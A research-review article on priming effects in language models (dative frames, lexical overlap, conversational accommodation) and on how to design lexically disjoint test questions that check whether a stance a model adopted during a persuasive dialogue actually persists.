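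Another of their experiments better separates the effect of a word from the effect of its meaning. After reading "The man accepted the post in the accountancy firm", ChatGPT had to give a word associated with "post". It chose one related to jobs in 53 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent when it had read no such sentence. Replacing "post" with "job" in the sentence kept the meaning almost the same but removed most of the sentence's influence. The figure fell to 38 percent, which was not statistically significantly different from 33 percent.

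### Frames in freely generated text

All these results are at least two years old, and only the ChatGPT experiment looked at what a model writes. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, September 2026) is a larger study of generated text. It covers seven base models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Phi, Gemma, EuroLLM and Qwen families. Base models have learned to continue text but have had no further training as chat assistants. Pucci and colleagues chose them to keep the effects of instruction tuning out of the results, so it is unclear how far their figures apply to an assistant.

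Each model read a prime and the beginning of a second sentence, called the stem, and continued from there. The researchers kept the first complete sentence. They used four conditions:

| Condition | What the model reads first | How the stem begins |
|---|---|---|
| No context | nothing | "The student sent the" |
| Non-dative | a sentence in neither frame, such as "Roger is lucky" | the same |
| Unrelated | a sentence in one of the two frames, for example about somebody giving a man a toy | the same |
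| Coherent | the same sentence about the toy | with the person last mentioned: "The man sent the" |

A prime and stem counted as "unrelated" if they had no words in common and the cosine similarity of their verbs was at most 0.5. Cosine similarity compares the lists of numbers that a language-processing program uses to represent two words. It is close to 1 for words that occur in similar contexts and close to 0 for words that have little to do with each other.

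These criteria restrict the researchers' input, but the model can still take words from the prime when it completes the stem. In one example from the paper, the prime is "The princess gave a book to the man" and the stem is "The student sent a". The model's completion, "book to the teacher", repeats both the sentence frame and the word "book".

The next table shows how often the models produced each frame. The figures are simple averages of the rates that Pucci and colleagues give for the seven models.

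| Text before the stem | Prepositional completions | Double-object completions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Non-dative sentence | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Unrelated dative prime in the other frame | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| Unrelated dative prime in the same frame | 27.3% | 9.0% |
| Coherent dative prime in the same frame | 33.3% | 21.2% |

Every model used each frame more often after an unrelated prime in that frame than in any of the first three conditions. The rates are low because most completions of "The student sent the" used neither frame.

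The third row matters most for designing a control. An unrelated prepositional prime raised the rate of prepositional completions by about 18 points compared with no context, but a double-object prime also raised it by almost 11 points, despite using the other frame. Presumably a sentence about giving something to somebody makes another such sentence more likely, whichever frame it takes. Only the remaining 7 points or so reflect the match between frames. Comparing the primed condition only with an empty context would therefore overestimate frame priming by a factor of more than two. The before-and-after comparison in a persistence test has the same weakness.

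### Absolute and relative effects

The prepositional frame shows more priming in percentage points, but the double object shows more in relative terms. Compared with a prime in the other frame, a matching prime raised the rate of the prepositional frame by 7.4 percentage points, a 37 percent increase. It raised the rate of the double object by 4.7 points, which more than doubled it.

Pucci and colleagues had expected more priming for the rarer double object, as in the earlier experiments on fixed sentences. They suggest that the models' general preference for the prepositional frame may have diluted the effect. The relative difference was statistically significant only against the strictest of the three baselines. The absolute difference was borderline against that baseline and clear against the other two.

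Log odds offer a simpler explanation. The matching prime added about 0.4 to the log odds of the prepositional frame and 0.8 to those of the double object, so the double object had the larger increase. But the same increase in log odds produces about four times as many percentage points at a starting rate of 20 percent as at 4 percent. On this reading, the generated text agrees with the inverse frequency effect. The choice of measure also matters for stance results. If an argument raises one model's agreement from 4 to 9 percent and another's from 20 to 27 percent, the second has the larger change in percentage points but the smaller change in odds.

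### What the hand-labelled sentences support

Pucci and colleagues had too many sentences to label by hand, so they trained a classifier to recognise the two frames. It agreed with human labels on 86 to 90 percent of generated sentences from three of the models, but most sentences contain neither frame, and those are easy to classify. The classifier missed between 35 and 42 percent of the double objects, and between 28 and 50 percent of the sentences it labelled as prepositional were something else. If it makes these errors equally often in every condition, they would mostly make differences between conditions harder to detect. The errors also make the exact rates in the table unreliable.

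The researchers also analysed 2,700 hand-labelled completions from those three models. The evidence for double-object priming was much weaker there:

| Model | No context | Non-dative prime | Unrelated double-object prime | Coherent double-object prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 5% | 9% | 7% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 5% | 4% | 18% |
| Phi-2 | 8% | 5% | 9% | 19% |

With unrelated primes, two of the three models produced fewer double objects than after a non-dative sentence, and none of the differences was significant. The rate of the prepositional frame rose in all three models, but only Phi-2's increase over no context, from 6 to 22 percent, was significant after correction for multiple tests.

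Each percentage comes from only 100 sentences. In the full data, unrelated primes raised these three models' double-object rates by 3 to 6 points over no context, and a sample of 100 would often miss a change that small. The hand-labelled results are therefore consistent with the full data, but they can't confirm the effect of unrelated double objects.

Coherent primes raised double-object production in the hand-labelled sample too, significantly in two of the three models. A prime counts as coherent here if the stem reuses one of its nouns. For example, "The man sent the" continues a story about the man, but it also repeats the word "man". Pucci and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of continuing the story from the effect of repeating the word, so some or all of the increase could be a lexical boost.

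### Completions that repeat the frame also repeat the words

Pucci and colleagues also compared completions that matched the prime's frame with completions that did not. The matching ones shared more words with the prime and were closer to it in meaning, even in the unrelated condition, where the stem had been chosen to share nothing with the prime.

Their main overlap score is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. In the princess example, the prime has seven distinct words. The completion "book to the teacher" has four, and shares "book", "to" and "the" with the prime. Together the two texts contain eight distinct words, so the score is 3/8, or 0.38.

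A completion that left out the book would still score fairly high. "Letter to the teacher" shares only the function words "to" and "the" with the prime, which gives 2/9, or 0.22. The published description of the score does not mention removing function words. A prepositional completion nearly always contains "to" or "for", so some of its extra overlap could come from the frame itself. Double objects need no preposition, but their overlap also rose, from 0.06 to 0.14 in Phi-2 with unrelated primes. Repeated articles such as "a" could account for some of that increase.

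Across the seven models, matching completions in the unrelated condition scored between 0.83 and 1.14 standard deviations higher on word overlap. On two measures of sentence meaning, the difference was between 0.40 and 0.70. The gain on the meaning measures was less consistent for double objects and was not significant in some models.

The comparison itself probably accounts for some of the gain in similarity of meaning. Many of the completions that didn't match the prime's frame used neither dative frame, such as "The student sent a letter." A completion in either dative frame describes somebody passing something to somebody else, as the prime does, so it would tend to be closer in meaning to the prime even if the model had picked up only the frame.

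The comparison also can't establish causation, because Pucci and colleagues sorted the completions after the models had written them. Reusing the prime's sentence frame could make a model more likely to reuse its words, or the reverse. Both could also have another cause, such as the model happening to stay close to the prime in that completion. The researchers describe the link as an association and leave its direction open.

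They add that coherent primes increased word repetition more than unrelated ones did, by 0.093 compared with 0.037 on the overlap score, while the gains in meaning were about equal. These averages match the figures for the three hand-labelled models, so this result seems to come from a much smaller set of data than the rest.

### Is it the frame at all?

Psycholinguists began studying priming in models to find out whether models represent grammar, so they have argued at length about whether shared words could explain the results. The best-known argument that shared words could explain them is Kodner and Gupta's *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models* (2020).

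Their target was a 2019 experiment by Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen on LSTMs, an older type of neural network. The researchers trained each model a little further on 20 sentences of one type, rather than putting a prime in the context. One type was sentences with a relative clause, such as "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers". They then measured how much the extra training raised the probability the model gave to new sentences of the same type and of other types. The increase was larger for the same type, which suggested that the models had represented a shared grammatical structure.

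Kodner and Gupta repeated the test with two systems that could not have used grammar in this way. The first was an n-gram model, which predicts each word from at most the three words before it. The second was the original LSTM, but they scrambled the words in the extra training sentences. For six of the seven sentence types, both systems improved more on the type used in the extra training than on other types. The improvements were smaller than in the original experiment, but that experiment had set no minimum size for a meaningful effect, so both systems would have passed.

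They offer two explanations. First, sentences of the same type share short word sequences, such as "that the" in the sentence about the cake, and an n-gram model can learn those. Second, each sentence had to make sense, which limited the words that could appear in each type. Words that fit the same type tend to resemble each other in other ways, so they can help identify a sentence's type even when they are scrambled.

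Sinclair and colleagues address the second explanation well by comparing two primes with the same nouns and verb. Any resemblance between those words and the target is therefore present on both sides of the subtraction. If the words in each prime about the pilot were scrambled, almost the only difference between the two would be the word "for". The target has "to" instead, so exact repetition of the preposition can't explain the effect, but one preposition could still make another more likely.

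Sinclair and colleagues address the first explanation less completely. Every sentence in their main test follows a fixed template, so a model could succeed by repeating a sequence of word types (article, noun, verb, article, noun) without representing any larger structure. They tried to break up the sequence by adding phrases, as in "a lady with a red bag". The priming effect remained positive but fell in several conditions. Pucci and colleagues report that about 70 percent of the matching completions were longer than the prime, so most did not copy its pattern word for word.

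Kodner and Gupta also suggested a test with grammatical nonsense, which would weaken the clues from word meaning. Sinclair and colleagues ran such a test with nonsensical primes, and the priming effect disappeared for two of the four frames, which supports the sceptics for at least those two.

A second challenge is that the effect may not be general. In *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023) argue that testing a single model is like testing a single person. They create variants of a model by randomly switching off some of its artificial neurons, and check whether an effect holds across the group. They revisited the priming experiment of Sinclair and colleagues this way and concluded that language models "don't tend to exhibit structural priming effects".

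Roberts and colleagues' choice of models probably explains much of the disagreement. Of the nine models they list, five are versions of BERT or the closely related RoBERTa, which fill in missing words. Sinclair and colleagues had also found only a bias in models of that kind. The list includes three smaller GPT-2 models but not GPT-2 Large or GPT-2 XL, the two that had shown priming for every frame. The later studies used larger models and did find priming, although Jumelet and colleagues found it was often lopsided.

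Arabella Sinclair is an author of all three controlled studies, so they are not fully independent. The study by Cai and colleagues is independent of hers, but it does not control for the word "to". Jumelet and colleagues also cite work by other groups that found priming between languages, which is useful evidence because sentences in different languages usually share few words.

Both sides of this dispute agree that wording carries over. The sceptics attribute this to words and short sequences, while their opponents attribute some of it to abstract structure. Recent evidence suggests that words affect priming more in models than in people. "Structural priming in humans and large language models" (Sinclair and others, *Journal of Memory and Language*, 2026) compared the two directly and, according to Pucci and colleagues, found that models predict human priming less well when prime and target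 share function words. The dispute makes little difference to a stance test, because under either explanation a model can repeat a frame without keeping the stance.

### Controlling the words or the frame alone

In the car-free streets dialogue, the user keeps putting the same vocabulary in the same frame, as in "What a city needs is livable streets." A researcher might remove that vocabulary from the later test and ask the model to finish "What a hospital needs is ...", but this test still reuses the frame. The results for generated text suggest that an answer in the old frame is also more likely to contain the old words, so "livable" could return even though it wasn't in the question.

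Changing only the frame has the opposite problem. If the researcher asks for one sentence of advice on how to reclaim a neglected park, repeating "reclaim" can still make the model more likely to reuse the frame in which the word first appeared. When the stem reused a single noun, the average rate of double-object completions rose from 9 to 21 percent. A real dialogue also contains many primes instead of one, and their effects can build up.

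The size of the risk is uncertain because these experiments used one English alternation and none tested a frame like "What a city needs is ...". But a researcher can't assume that removing one kind of repetition leaves only the other. If a paraphrase replaces "reclaim" with "take back" but keeps every "What a city needs is ...", that frame may make the rest of the original wording more likely to return.

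## How long reused wording lasts across a conversation

Jeong and colleagues placed eight distractor turns before their final question. If the effect of earlier wording wore off within a few turns, an answer that still favoured the user's side after eight would be fairly good evidence of a persistent stance. Most priming experiments so far can't show how quickly the effect wears off, because they put the prime directly before the target.

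### Moving the prime further away

Sinclair and colleagues tested how the distance between prime and target affects priming in GPT-2 Large. They used four-sentence contexts containing the prime and three short filler sentences, such as "you might come" and "he did remain". The priming effect was largest when the prime came last. When all three filler sentences, about nine words in total, separated the prime from the target, the effect was still fairly high for active and passive sentences but had dropped sharply for the two dative frames.

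This looks encouraging for distractor turns, but the comparison has a flaw. The researchers calculated

log P(target | fillers and same-frame prime) − log P(target | other-frame prime alone)

The second term is the same wherever the prime is placed, so it cancels out when two positions are compared, and the decline with distance is real. But a value of zero would mean only that the target was as likely as it was right after a sentence in the other frame, not that priming had gone. Because the other-frame prime never moved, part of the decline could also be the loss of a more general effect, such as the one Pucci and colleagues found, in which any sentence about giving tends to make another more likely.

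A persuasive user also repeats the same frame many times. In a separate experiment, Sinclair and colleagues put one to five primes before the target, none related to it in vocabulary. The priming effect grew with each added prime in all four frames. They again used a single prime in the other frame as the comparison, so some of the growth may come from reading more short, simple sentences of any kind. Comparing five primes in one frame with five in the other would have been a fairer test.

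These experiments did not put fillers after several primes, as a persistence test does. The priming effect of ten repetitions of "What a city needs is ..." might fade as quickly as the effect of one, or much more slowly.

### Repetition over hundreds of tokens

An older paper, *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues, 2022), used much longer contexts. It tested whether models assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs like "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", first with no preceding text and then with up to 1,000 tokens of other text in front of both sentences. The models, GPT-2 and five versions of Meta's OPT, had up to 6.7 billion parameters.

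Putting grammatical sentences of the same type before the test pair raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Sentences with the same type of error had a far stronger effect, lowering the largest model's accuracy by more than 70 points once the context was longer than 700 tokens. At that length, the model mostly preferred the ungrammatical sentence. Errors of other types lowered its accuracy by at most 20 points, and Wikipedia extracts had no significant effect at any length.

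The effect of a repeated pattern kept growing far beyond the five sentences that Sinclair and colleagues tested. When Sinha and colleagues compared sentence types, they found a correlation of only 0.18 between word overlap and accuracy, so a researcher who relied on an overlap score would have missed most of the effect.

The Wikipedia result suggests that unrelated text has little effect by itself. It doesn't show that unrelated text cancels the effect of earlier text, because the researchers never placed it between the matching sentences and the test pair. The models were also small by current standards and had no chat training.

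### Two copies of GPT-4o in conversation

Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, looked for lasting reuse of grammar across whole conversations. They created 17 agents from GPT-4o by giving each one a different style of speech, such as poetic and full of imagery, or blunt and without filler. Each pair of agents discussed the question "What makes a day a good day?", which produced 136 conversations. The researchers discarded 12 that ended in repeating loops.

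They then compared repetition within and across conversations:

1. They took the first 49 percent and the last 49 percent of each conversation and dropped the middle, so that repetition between neighbouring turns would not count.
2. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, broke every sentence down into rules, such as "a verb phrase can consist of a verb and two noun phrases".
3. For each rule that a speaker used in the last part, they checked whether the other speaker had used it in the first part of the same conversation.
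4. They made the same check against the first part of a randomly chosen different conversation.

All the conversations had the same topic, so subject matter alone can't easily explain a higher rate in step 3 than in step 4. The researchers also removed structures with identical words.

The match rate was slightly higher within a conversation than across different conversations. For a rule of average frequency, the fitted statistical model implies a 13.8 percent chance of a match in the same conversation and 11.6 percent in a different one, an increase in the odds of about 22 percent. The same analysis of 650 telephone conversations between people gave an increase in the odds of about 26 percent.

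A second experiment tracked the change over time. Two of the agents, one smooth and reassuring and the other analytical, had 520 conversations on the same topic, of which 506 were usable. Kandra and colleagues split these into 200-word sections and measured how much the two agents' mixtures of grammatical rules differed in each. The difference shrank throughout the conversation, with the strongest adaptation in the first 200 words.

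This second result has another possible explanation. Both agents are GPT-4o with a style instruction at the start of the context. If the instruction lost influence as the conversation grew, both would drift back to GPT-4o's ordinary style and become more alike without adapting to each other. This is less of a problem for the first experiment, because such drift should also make speakers resemble those in other conversations.

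Neither experiment measures how long the effect of a single phrase lasts. Each speaker keeps talking in much the same way, so a structure from the first part can recur many times before the end. Distractor turns stop this repetition, at least by the user.

### Echoes in real conversations

Conversations between two copies of a model may not resemble a model's conversations with people. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat dataset in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The sample had about 2,500 to 5,000 conversations per language, with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 as the models.

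The measure is a difference between two probabilities:

P(reply contains the feature | message contains it) − P(reply contains the feature)

Suppose that 30 percent of all ChatGPT's replies contain the word "community", but 70 percent of its replies to messages with that word do. The score would be 0.40. Blevins calculated it for 100 frequent nouns and for nine classes of function words, such as articles and negations, and did the same for users replying to ChatGPT. Two collections of conversations between people provided a comparison. These are the English results:

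| Feature | ChatGPT replying to users | Users replying to ChatGPT | People replying to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 0.442 | 0.141 | 0.103 to 0.132 |
| Function words, average | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.020 to 0.036 |
| Negations alone | 0.213 | 0.081 | −0.005 to 0.012 |

In all eight languages, ChatGPT echoed users' nouns and function words more than users echoed ChatGPT's. Noun scores ranged from 0.360 to 0.590 for ChatGPT and from 0.107 to 0.144 for users.

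ChatGPT was 21 percentage points more likely than usual to use a negation such as "not" when the user had just used one. A scorer that treats negative wording as a sign of opposition could mistake this repeated wording for a stance.

The noun score may reflect shared topic as well as reused wording. Subtracting the usual rate removes the effect of words that ChatGPT uses often. For six of the languages, Blevins also kept only nouns with at least one synonym, so that a speaker could have chosen another word. But "code", "game" and "company" all passed this filter in English. Anyone answering a question about a code error will probably write "code", and a model has to answer the user's question, while a user is free to change the subject. Blevins did not compare replies with other replies on the same topic, so the threefold difference between ChatGPT and its users can't all be attributed to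 lexical priming. The function-word scores depend less on topic, and they show only about a twofold difference.

Another comparison suggests that topic accounts for a lot. In *LLMs stick to the point, humans to style*, Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau found that models' answers were closer to the question in meaning than people's answers were, but less close in style.

Blevins found no consistent change in the scores over the course of a conversation. Of 32 trends, 10 were statistically significant, some upward and some downward. ChatGPT's noun score rose by 0.008 per turn in English and fell by 0.053 per turn in Chinese. ChatGPT mostly echoed a user's latest message about as strongly late in a conversation as early on.

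Each score compares a reply only with the message just before it, so the scores don't show whether words from the first message were still returning at the end. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) compared function words within and between 1,319 WildChat conversations with GPT-4o, a method closer to that of Kandra and colleagues. The model adapted strongly in its first reply and then levelled off. Kandra and colleagues also saw the strongest adaptation at the start, but in their study it continued afterwards.

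Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, tested whether users and models come to write sentences of similar complexity. They divided each conversation into eight phases and counted the conversations in which the gap between the speakers narrowed. In 7,850 English conversations with various models, the gap in overall complexity score narrowed in 41 percent, compared with 47 percent after the turns were shuffled at random, so this score showed no convergence. None of the other three single measures did either. They did find a trend when they tested whether one speaker's change on one measure matched the other speaker's change on a different measure, but it is unclear what this means for wording. A model can reuse a user's frame inside much longer sentences, so measuring sentence complexity would be a poor substitute for checking directly for reused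 wording.

### The model's own replies

All of this concerns the other speaker's wording, but the model's own replies are in the context too, and contextual entrainment doesn't require a word to come from somebody else. If a researcher asks the persuaded model to sum up its position, it may write, "What a city needs is livable streets," repeating the slogan closer to the final test.

Sinclair and colleagues measured an upper limit for priming in GPT-2 Large by using the same sentence as both prime and target. An active sentence was about 12 times as likely after itself as after its passive version (a priming effect of 2.5), and a double-object sentence was about 24,000 times as likely after itself as after its prepositional version (an effect of 10.1). The effect would presumably be smaller in a chat model with eight turns between prime and target. Still, if the test asks for the position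 again, the model can most easily stay consistent by copying its earlier summary.

Kandra and colleagues had 17 GPT-4o agents talk to copies of themselves and discarded the conversations of four, where reuse became so extreme that the replies collapsed into short repeating patterns. Each reply in these loops gave the model another copy of the text to continue.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, provide some indirect evidence on whose words a model follows. They gave 16 Gemma and Llama models the first five turns of conversations written by people and asked them to continue as one of the two speakers. On most measures, the model's sixth turn was closer to its assigned speaker's earlier turns than to the other speaker's. People showed the same pattern. The measures included turn length, function words and the share of new words.

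Proper nouns behaved differently, with the models reusing names from the fifth turn much more than names from earlier turns. This jump was larger than in the human replies. Blevins and colleagues interpret it as a bias towards recent words. They also saw small increases for the first turn in several datasets, so influence may not simply decline with distance.

A person wrote the speaker's earlier turns, so this experiment can't show that a model primes itself. Kandra and colleagues deliberately left out each agent's repetition of its own structures. They may not have excluded it completely, because one agent could use a structure, the other could copy it, and the first could then repeat it because of its own earlier use. Their analysis would count that as the first agent adapting to the second. A direct test would keep the user's messages fixed, replace the wording of the model's replies,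 and measure which wording reappears in its later replies.

Until someone runs such a test, it is safer not to ask the model for its position during the conversation. A researcher who needs an intermediate measurement can ask in a separate copy of the conversation and then discard that copy. This has the same effect as leaving the question and answer out of the history, as Huang and colleagues did.

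### What distractor turns can rule out

Distractor turns probably reduce the reuse of exact words from the messages just before them, because they add distance and give the model newer words to repeat. If an answer stays the same after eight turns about recipes and train times, the researcher can be fairly confident that the model isn't just repeating the user's last message before those turns.

Distractor turns can't rule out priming by the dialogue as a whole, because its repeated words and frames remain in the context. The turns can also renew them. A question about commuting brings back the dialogue's topic, and if the model calls a kitchen "livable" in a reply about home decoration, a word from the dialogue becomes recent again. A researcher should therefore search the model's distractor replies for the dialogue's vocabulary before counting them as distance from the dialogue.

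A stance that disappears after the distractors is just as ambiguous. If the model answers A, then B, then A again, it may have returned to A because the argument lost its influence, or because only the wording had supported B and the effect of that wording faded.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure the decay of wording and stance in the same conversations. They could take one persuasive dialogue and one neutral dialogue with the same turn structure, add k distractor turns to each, and calculate two differences:

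wording(k) = log P(old word | persuasive, k) − log P(old word | neutral, k)

stance(k) = log odds(agree | persuasive, k) − log odds(agree | neutral, k)

To measure lexical priming, researchers might score "reclaim" in "She wants to reclaim her evenings", which has nothing to do with streets. To measure the stance, they would ask about car-free streets in words the dialogue had not used. Repeating both measurements with k at 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, each time on a fresh copy of the conversation, would give a decay curve for each.

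If the wording curve reached zero by eight turns and the stance curve did not, priming by the measured words could hardly explain the remaining stance. If both fell together, the researcher could not tell which had caused the change. Frames and related words would need separate curves, since they may fade at different rates. None of the studies above measured wording and stance together, so they give no basis for choosing eight distractor turns over two or twenty.

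## Writing test questions that share no wording with the dialogue

Distractor turns leave the dialogue's wording in the context, but a researcher can keep that wording out of the test question. A test question is *lexically disjoint* if it shares no content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) with the dialogue and, as far as possible, no sentence frames.

*NOLIMA* (2025), by Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, uses questions like this to test how well models find information in long texts. In older tests, a model could often find a sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text because it shared words with the question. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example of the newer kind, in which the hidden sentence is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The model has to connect the opera house with the city,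 because it can't find the answer by matching words.

A disjoint question avoids repeating the dialogue's words just before the answer, but those words are still in the context. If the model answers in its own words, contextual entrainment can lead it to use "reclaim" again. If the researcher instead supplies two possible answers that also share no wording with the dialogue, direct repetition favours neither. A forced choice between newly worded options is therefore the format least confounded by the dialogue's wording, although it reveals less about what the model would write unprompted.

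### From the transcript to the question

The work goes in this order:

1. List what to avoid. Read the whole transcript, including the model's replies, and write down every content word with its family, so that "reclaim" also rules out "reclaimed" and "reclamation". Add the slogans and any sentence frame that recurs.
2. Write a question that uses nothing on the list.
3. Check the answer options and their labels against the same list.
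4. Measure the overlap that remains.
5. Show the question to raters who have not seen the dialogue, and ask them which answer a supporter of car-free streets would give. If they disagree, drop the question.

The model's replies complicate the first step because they differ from one conversation to the next. Even if the user never says "pedestrian", the model may say it in a third of the runs. It is safer to keep every run and report the overlap for each than to discard the runs that contain the word. A model that agrees with the user may also be more likely to talk about pedestrians, so discarding those runs could remove the cases in which the persuasion worked.

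The second step can introduce its own slant. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, wrote pairs of political questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Swapping the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2 percent for three closed ones. The terms in a pair do not always mean exactly the same thing, as the researchers acknowledge, so some reversals may be reasonable. Still, replacing "private cars" with "traffic" makes the question easier to say yes to, because few people like traffic.

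If the researcher asks the same question after a neutral dialogue, the slant affects both answers and mostly cancels out. It is still a problem if the model answers yes nearly every time, because the effect of persuasion then can't be detected. The researcher can catch this early by trying each question on the model without any dialogue.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had a language model suggest their pairs, then reviewed the pairs themselves. Blind raters are a stricter check, because whoever wrote a question already knows what it is supposed to measure.

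### Answer options and labels

A carefully worded question doesn't help if the options are "Reclaim the space" and "Leave it as it is". The order of the options can also affect the result, even when their wording is neutral. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested this with the Political Compass, a questionnaire that scores respondents on an economic axis and a social one. The order of the options and the phrasing of the instructions had statistically significant effects on both scores for all seven models with more than a billion parameters. The audit covered so many combinations that even a tiny effect would have been significant, so the result is a reason to check the options but doesn't show how much they matter.

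A persistence test has a further problem with labels, because a "B" that the model wrote earlier in the conversation can favour "B" the next time. New labels avoid the exact repetition. Swapping the labels also lets the researcher measure the advantage. Let s be the effect of the stance on the log odds of the user's side, and d the advantage of the letter "B". If the two simply add up, then

effect with the user's side labelled B = s + d

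effect with the user's side labelled A = s − d

The average of the two results is the stance effect, s, and half their difference is the label effect, d. If the first version gives 1.4 and the second gives 0.2, the stance effect is 0.8 and the label effect is 0.6. A researcher who used only the first version would overestimate the stance effect by 75 percent.

The dialogue can also prime the model to answer "yes." By the end of the dialogue about car-free streets, the model has probably told the user "yes, that's a good point" several times. A supporter of the closure should therefore answer no to half the questions, such as "Should a mayor let motorists into downtown?"

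### What the overlap scores miss

Pucci and colleagues used the Jaccard index to compare single sentences, but it is a poor choice for comparing a short question with a long dialogue. Suppose a question has six content words, all of which occur in a dialogue with 300 distinct content words. The Jaccard index is 6/300, or 0.02, which looks reassuringly low. A better score divides by the length of the question alone:

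overlap = (content words in the question that also occur in the dialogue) / (content words in the question)

This gives 6/6, or 1. The target is 0, measured after a program reduces every word to its base form, so that "reclaiming" counts as "reclaim".

The score doesn't reflect how often a word appears in the dialogue, so one mention counts as much as thirty. It also misses related words, such as "motorists" and "cars", which can prime each other. It misses shared sentence frames too. To find these, the researcher can replace each content word with its word class and search the dialogue for the resulting pattern, such as "what a [noun] [verb] is".

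*Embedding similarity* is the usual way to detect related meaning. An embedding model turns each whole text into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, |a| is the square root of a · a, and |b| is the square root of b · b.

Embedding similarity is much better for identifying an argument's topic than its side. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, used embedding models to search for arguments that supported or attacked a given claim. On one test set, 39.7 percent of the arguments that Qwen3-Embedding-8B returned were about the right claim but on the wrong side. Deleting the word that specified the side, such as "supporting", hardly changed the similarity scores. Further training cut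 that share to 2 percent, but on another dataset it raised the share of arguments that were on the right side of the wrong claim from 5.6 to 12.9 percent.

A question about closing streets and one about opening them could therefore get almost the same score, which is why the fifth step needs human raters. The lowest possible similarity is also a poor target, because a question about the same proposition has to be fairly close to the dialogue in meaning, and a very low score would suggest that it is now about something else. The score is more useful for ranking questions by distance from the dialogue.

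Low similarity doesn't rule out a shared frame either. Pucci and colleagues found frame priming even when the verbs had little in common. Their threshold applied only to the verbs, but whole sentences can also share a frame despite low similarity, as the ones about the city's shade and the orchestra's conductor do.

Tone can also carry over from the dialogue to a test question unnoticed. If the user has been urging the model to act before it is too late, a question that begins "Isn't it time that ..." invites the same urgency, whatever its topic. Neither score measures this, so after the raters have judged the question, they should read some excerpts from the dialogue and say whether the question sounds similar.

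### Four questions about car-free streets

For the car-free streets dialogue, a researcher might prepare these questions:

- Same words, same proposition: "Should cities close their central streets to private cars?"
- New words, same proposition: "Is a mayor right to keep motorists out of downtown?"
- New words, practical implication: "A town hall has one grant to spend. Should it build a multistorey garage or widen the pavements?"
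- Unrelated topic: "Should libraries lend tools as well as books?"

The third question was originally a choice between a parking block and wider pavements. But anyone who argues against cars for ten turns will mention parking, so "parking" was on the list and the researcher had to replace it.

Each question is asked in a separate copy of the conversation, once after the persuasive dialogue and once after a neutral one. The table shows how to interpret a difference between the two answers.

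| Question | Answers move towards the user's side | Answers do not move |
|---|---|---|
| Same words, same proposition | The dialogue had an effect, through the stance, the wording or both | The persuasion failed or wore off, so the other questions have little to detect |
| New words, same proposition | Exact repetition is an unlikely explanation, and stance persistence is a better one | If the first question moved, its wording may have been responsible |
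| Practical implication | The stance may have transferred to a new decision | The stance may be too narrow to reach this decision, or the question may be a poor test of it |
| Unrelated topic | The dialogue changed something general, such as how readily the model says yes | The model has not simply become more agreeable |

In the library question, taking the user's side means answering yes, so that question can check for general agreement only in other yes-or-no questions. The grant question therefore needs its own companion question, perhaps a choice between two projects for a museum.

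A positive result on the second question is the most useful of these, but it isn't conclusive, because "motorists" and "downtown" are related to the dialogue's vocabulary even though they don't repeat it. The third question has the same weakness, since a long conversation about walking could make anything to do with pavements more likely. Rewording the question can't remove the effect of a shared topic. That requires a control dialogue that uses the same vocabulary to argue for the opposite side.

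### When a question can't be disjoint, or is too distant

The main objection to this approach is that test questions can rarely avoid sharing any words with the dialogue. Kodner and Gupta were sceptical of banning all shared words in tests of grammar. They pointed out that a ban that included function words would greatly limit what researchers could study, and that a model needs something to generalise from. But keeping shared words to a minimum hadn't been enough in the experiment they criticised.

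Function words such as "the" and "to" are less of a problem in a stance test if both answer options contain the same ones, because they then favour neither side. Negations are an exception, because "not" can decide which side an answer is on, and ChatGPT strongly echoed users' negations in the conversations Blevins analysed.

Some content words have no substitute. It is hard to ask about nuclear power without saying "nuclear" or "reactor". Such a word should go in the question itself or in both options, where it can't give one answer an advantage. Changing a sentence's structure can be just as difficult. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, tried to rewrite 239 policy statements so that a verb became a noun phrase ("request" became "make a request for"), and got a valid version of only 122.

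More seriously, a question can be so distant from the dialogue's topic that it no longer measures the stance. If the model doesn't prefer wider pavements, it may have no stance on car-free streets, or it may have one that doesn't extend to pavements.

Changes in human attitudes are often that narrow. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) ran survey experiments on members of the public and political elites. They found that changing one attitude need not change related ones, even among people whose opinions normally go together. A later list of corrections, *Errata*, does not change that conclusion. The average effect on untargeted attitudes was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

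*Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems* reports a similar result from an experiment with 2,414 people in the United States. Facts about income inequality and social mobility had large effects on the beliefs they addressed and none on more peripheral ones. If people can genuinely change their minds about one thing and nothing else, a researcher shouldn't require a language model to change its answers on other topics before accepting that it has kept a stance.

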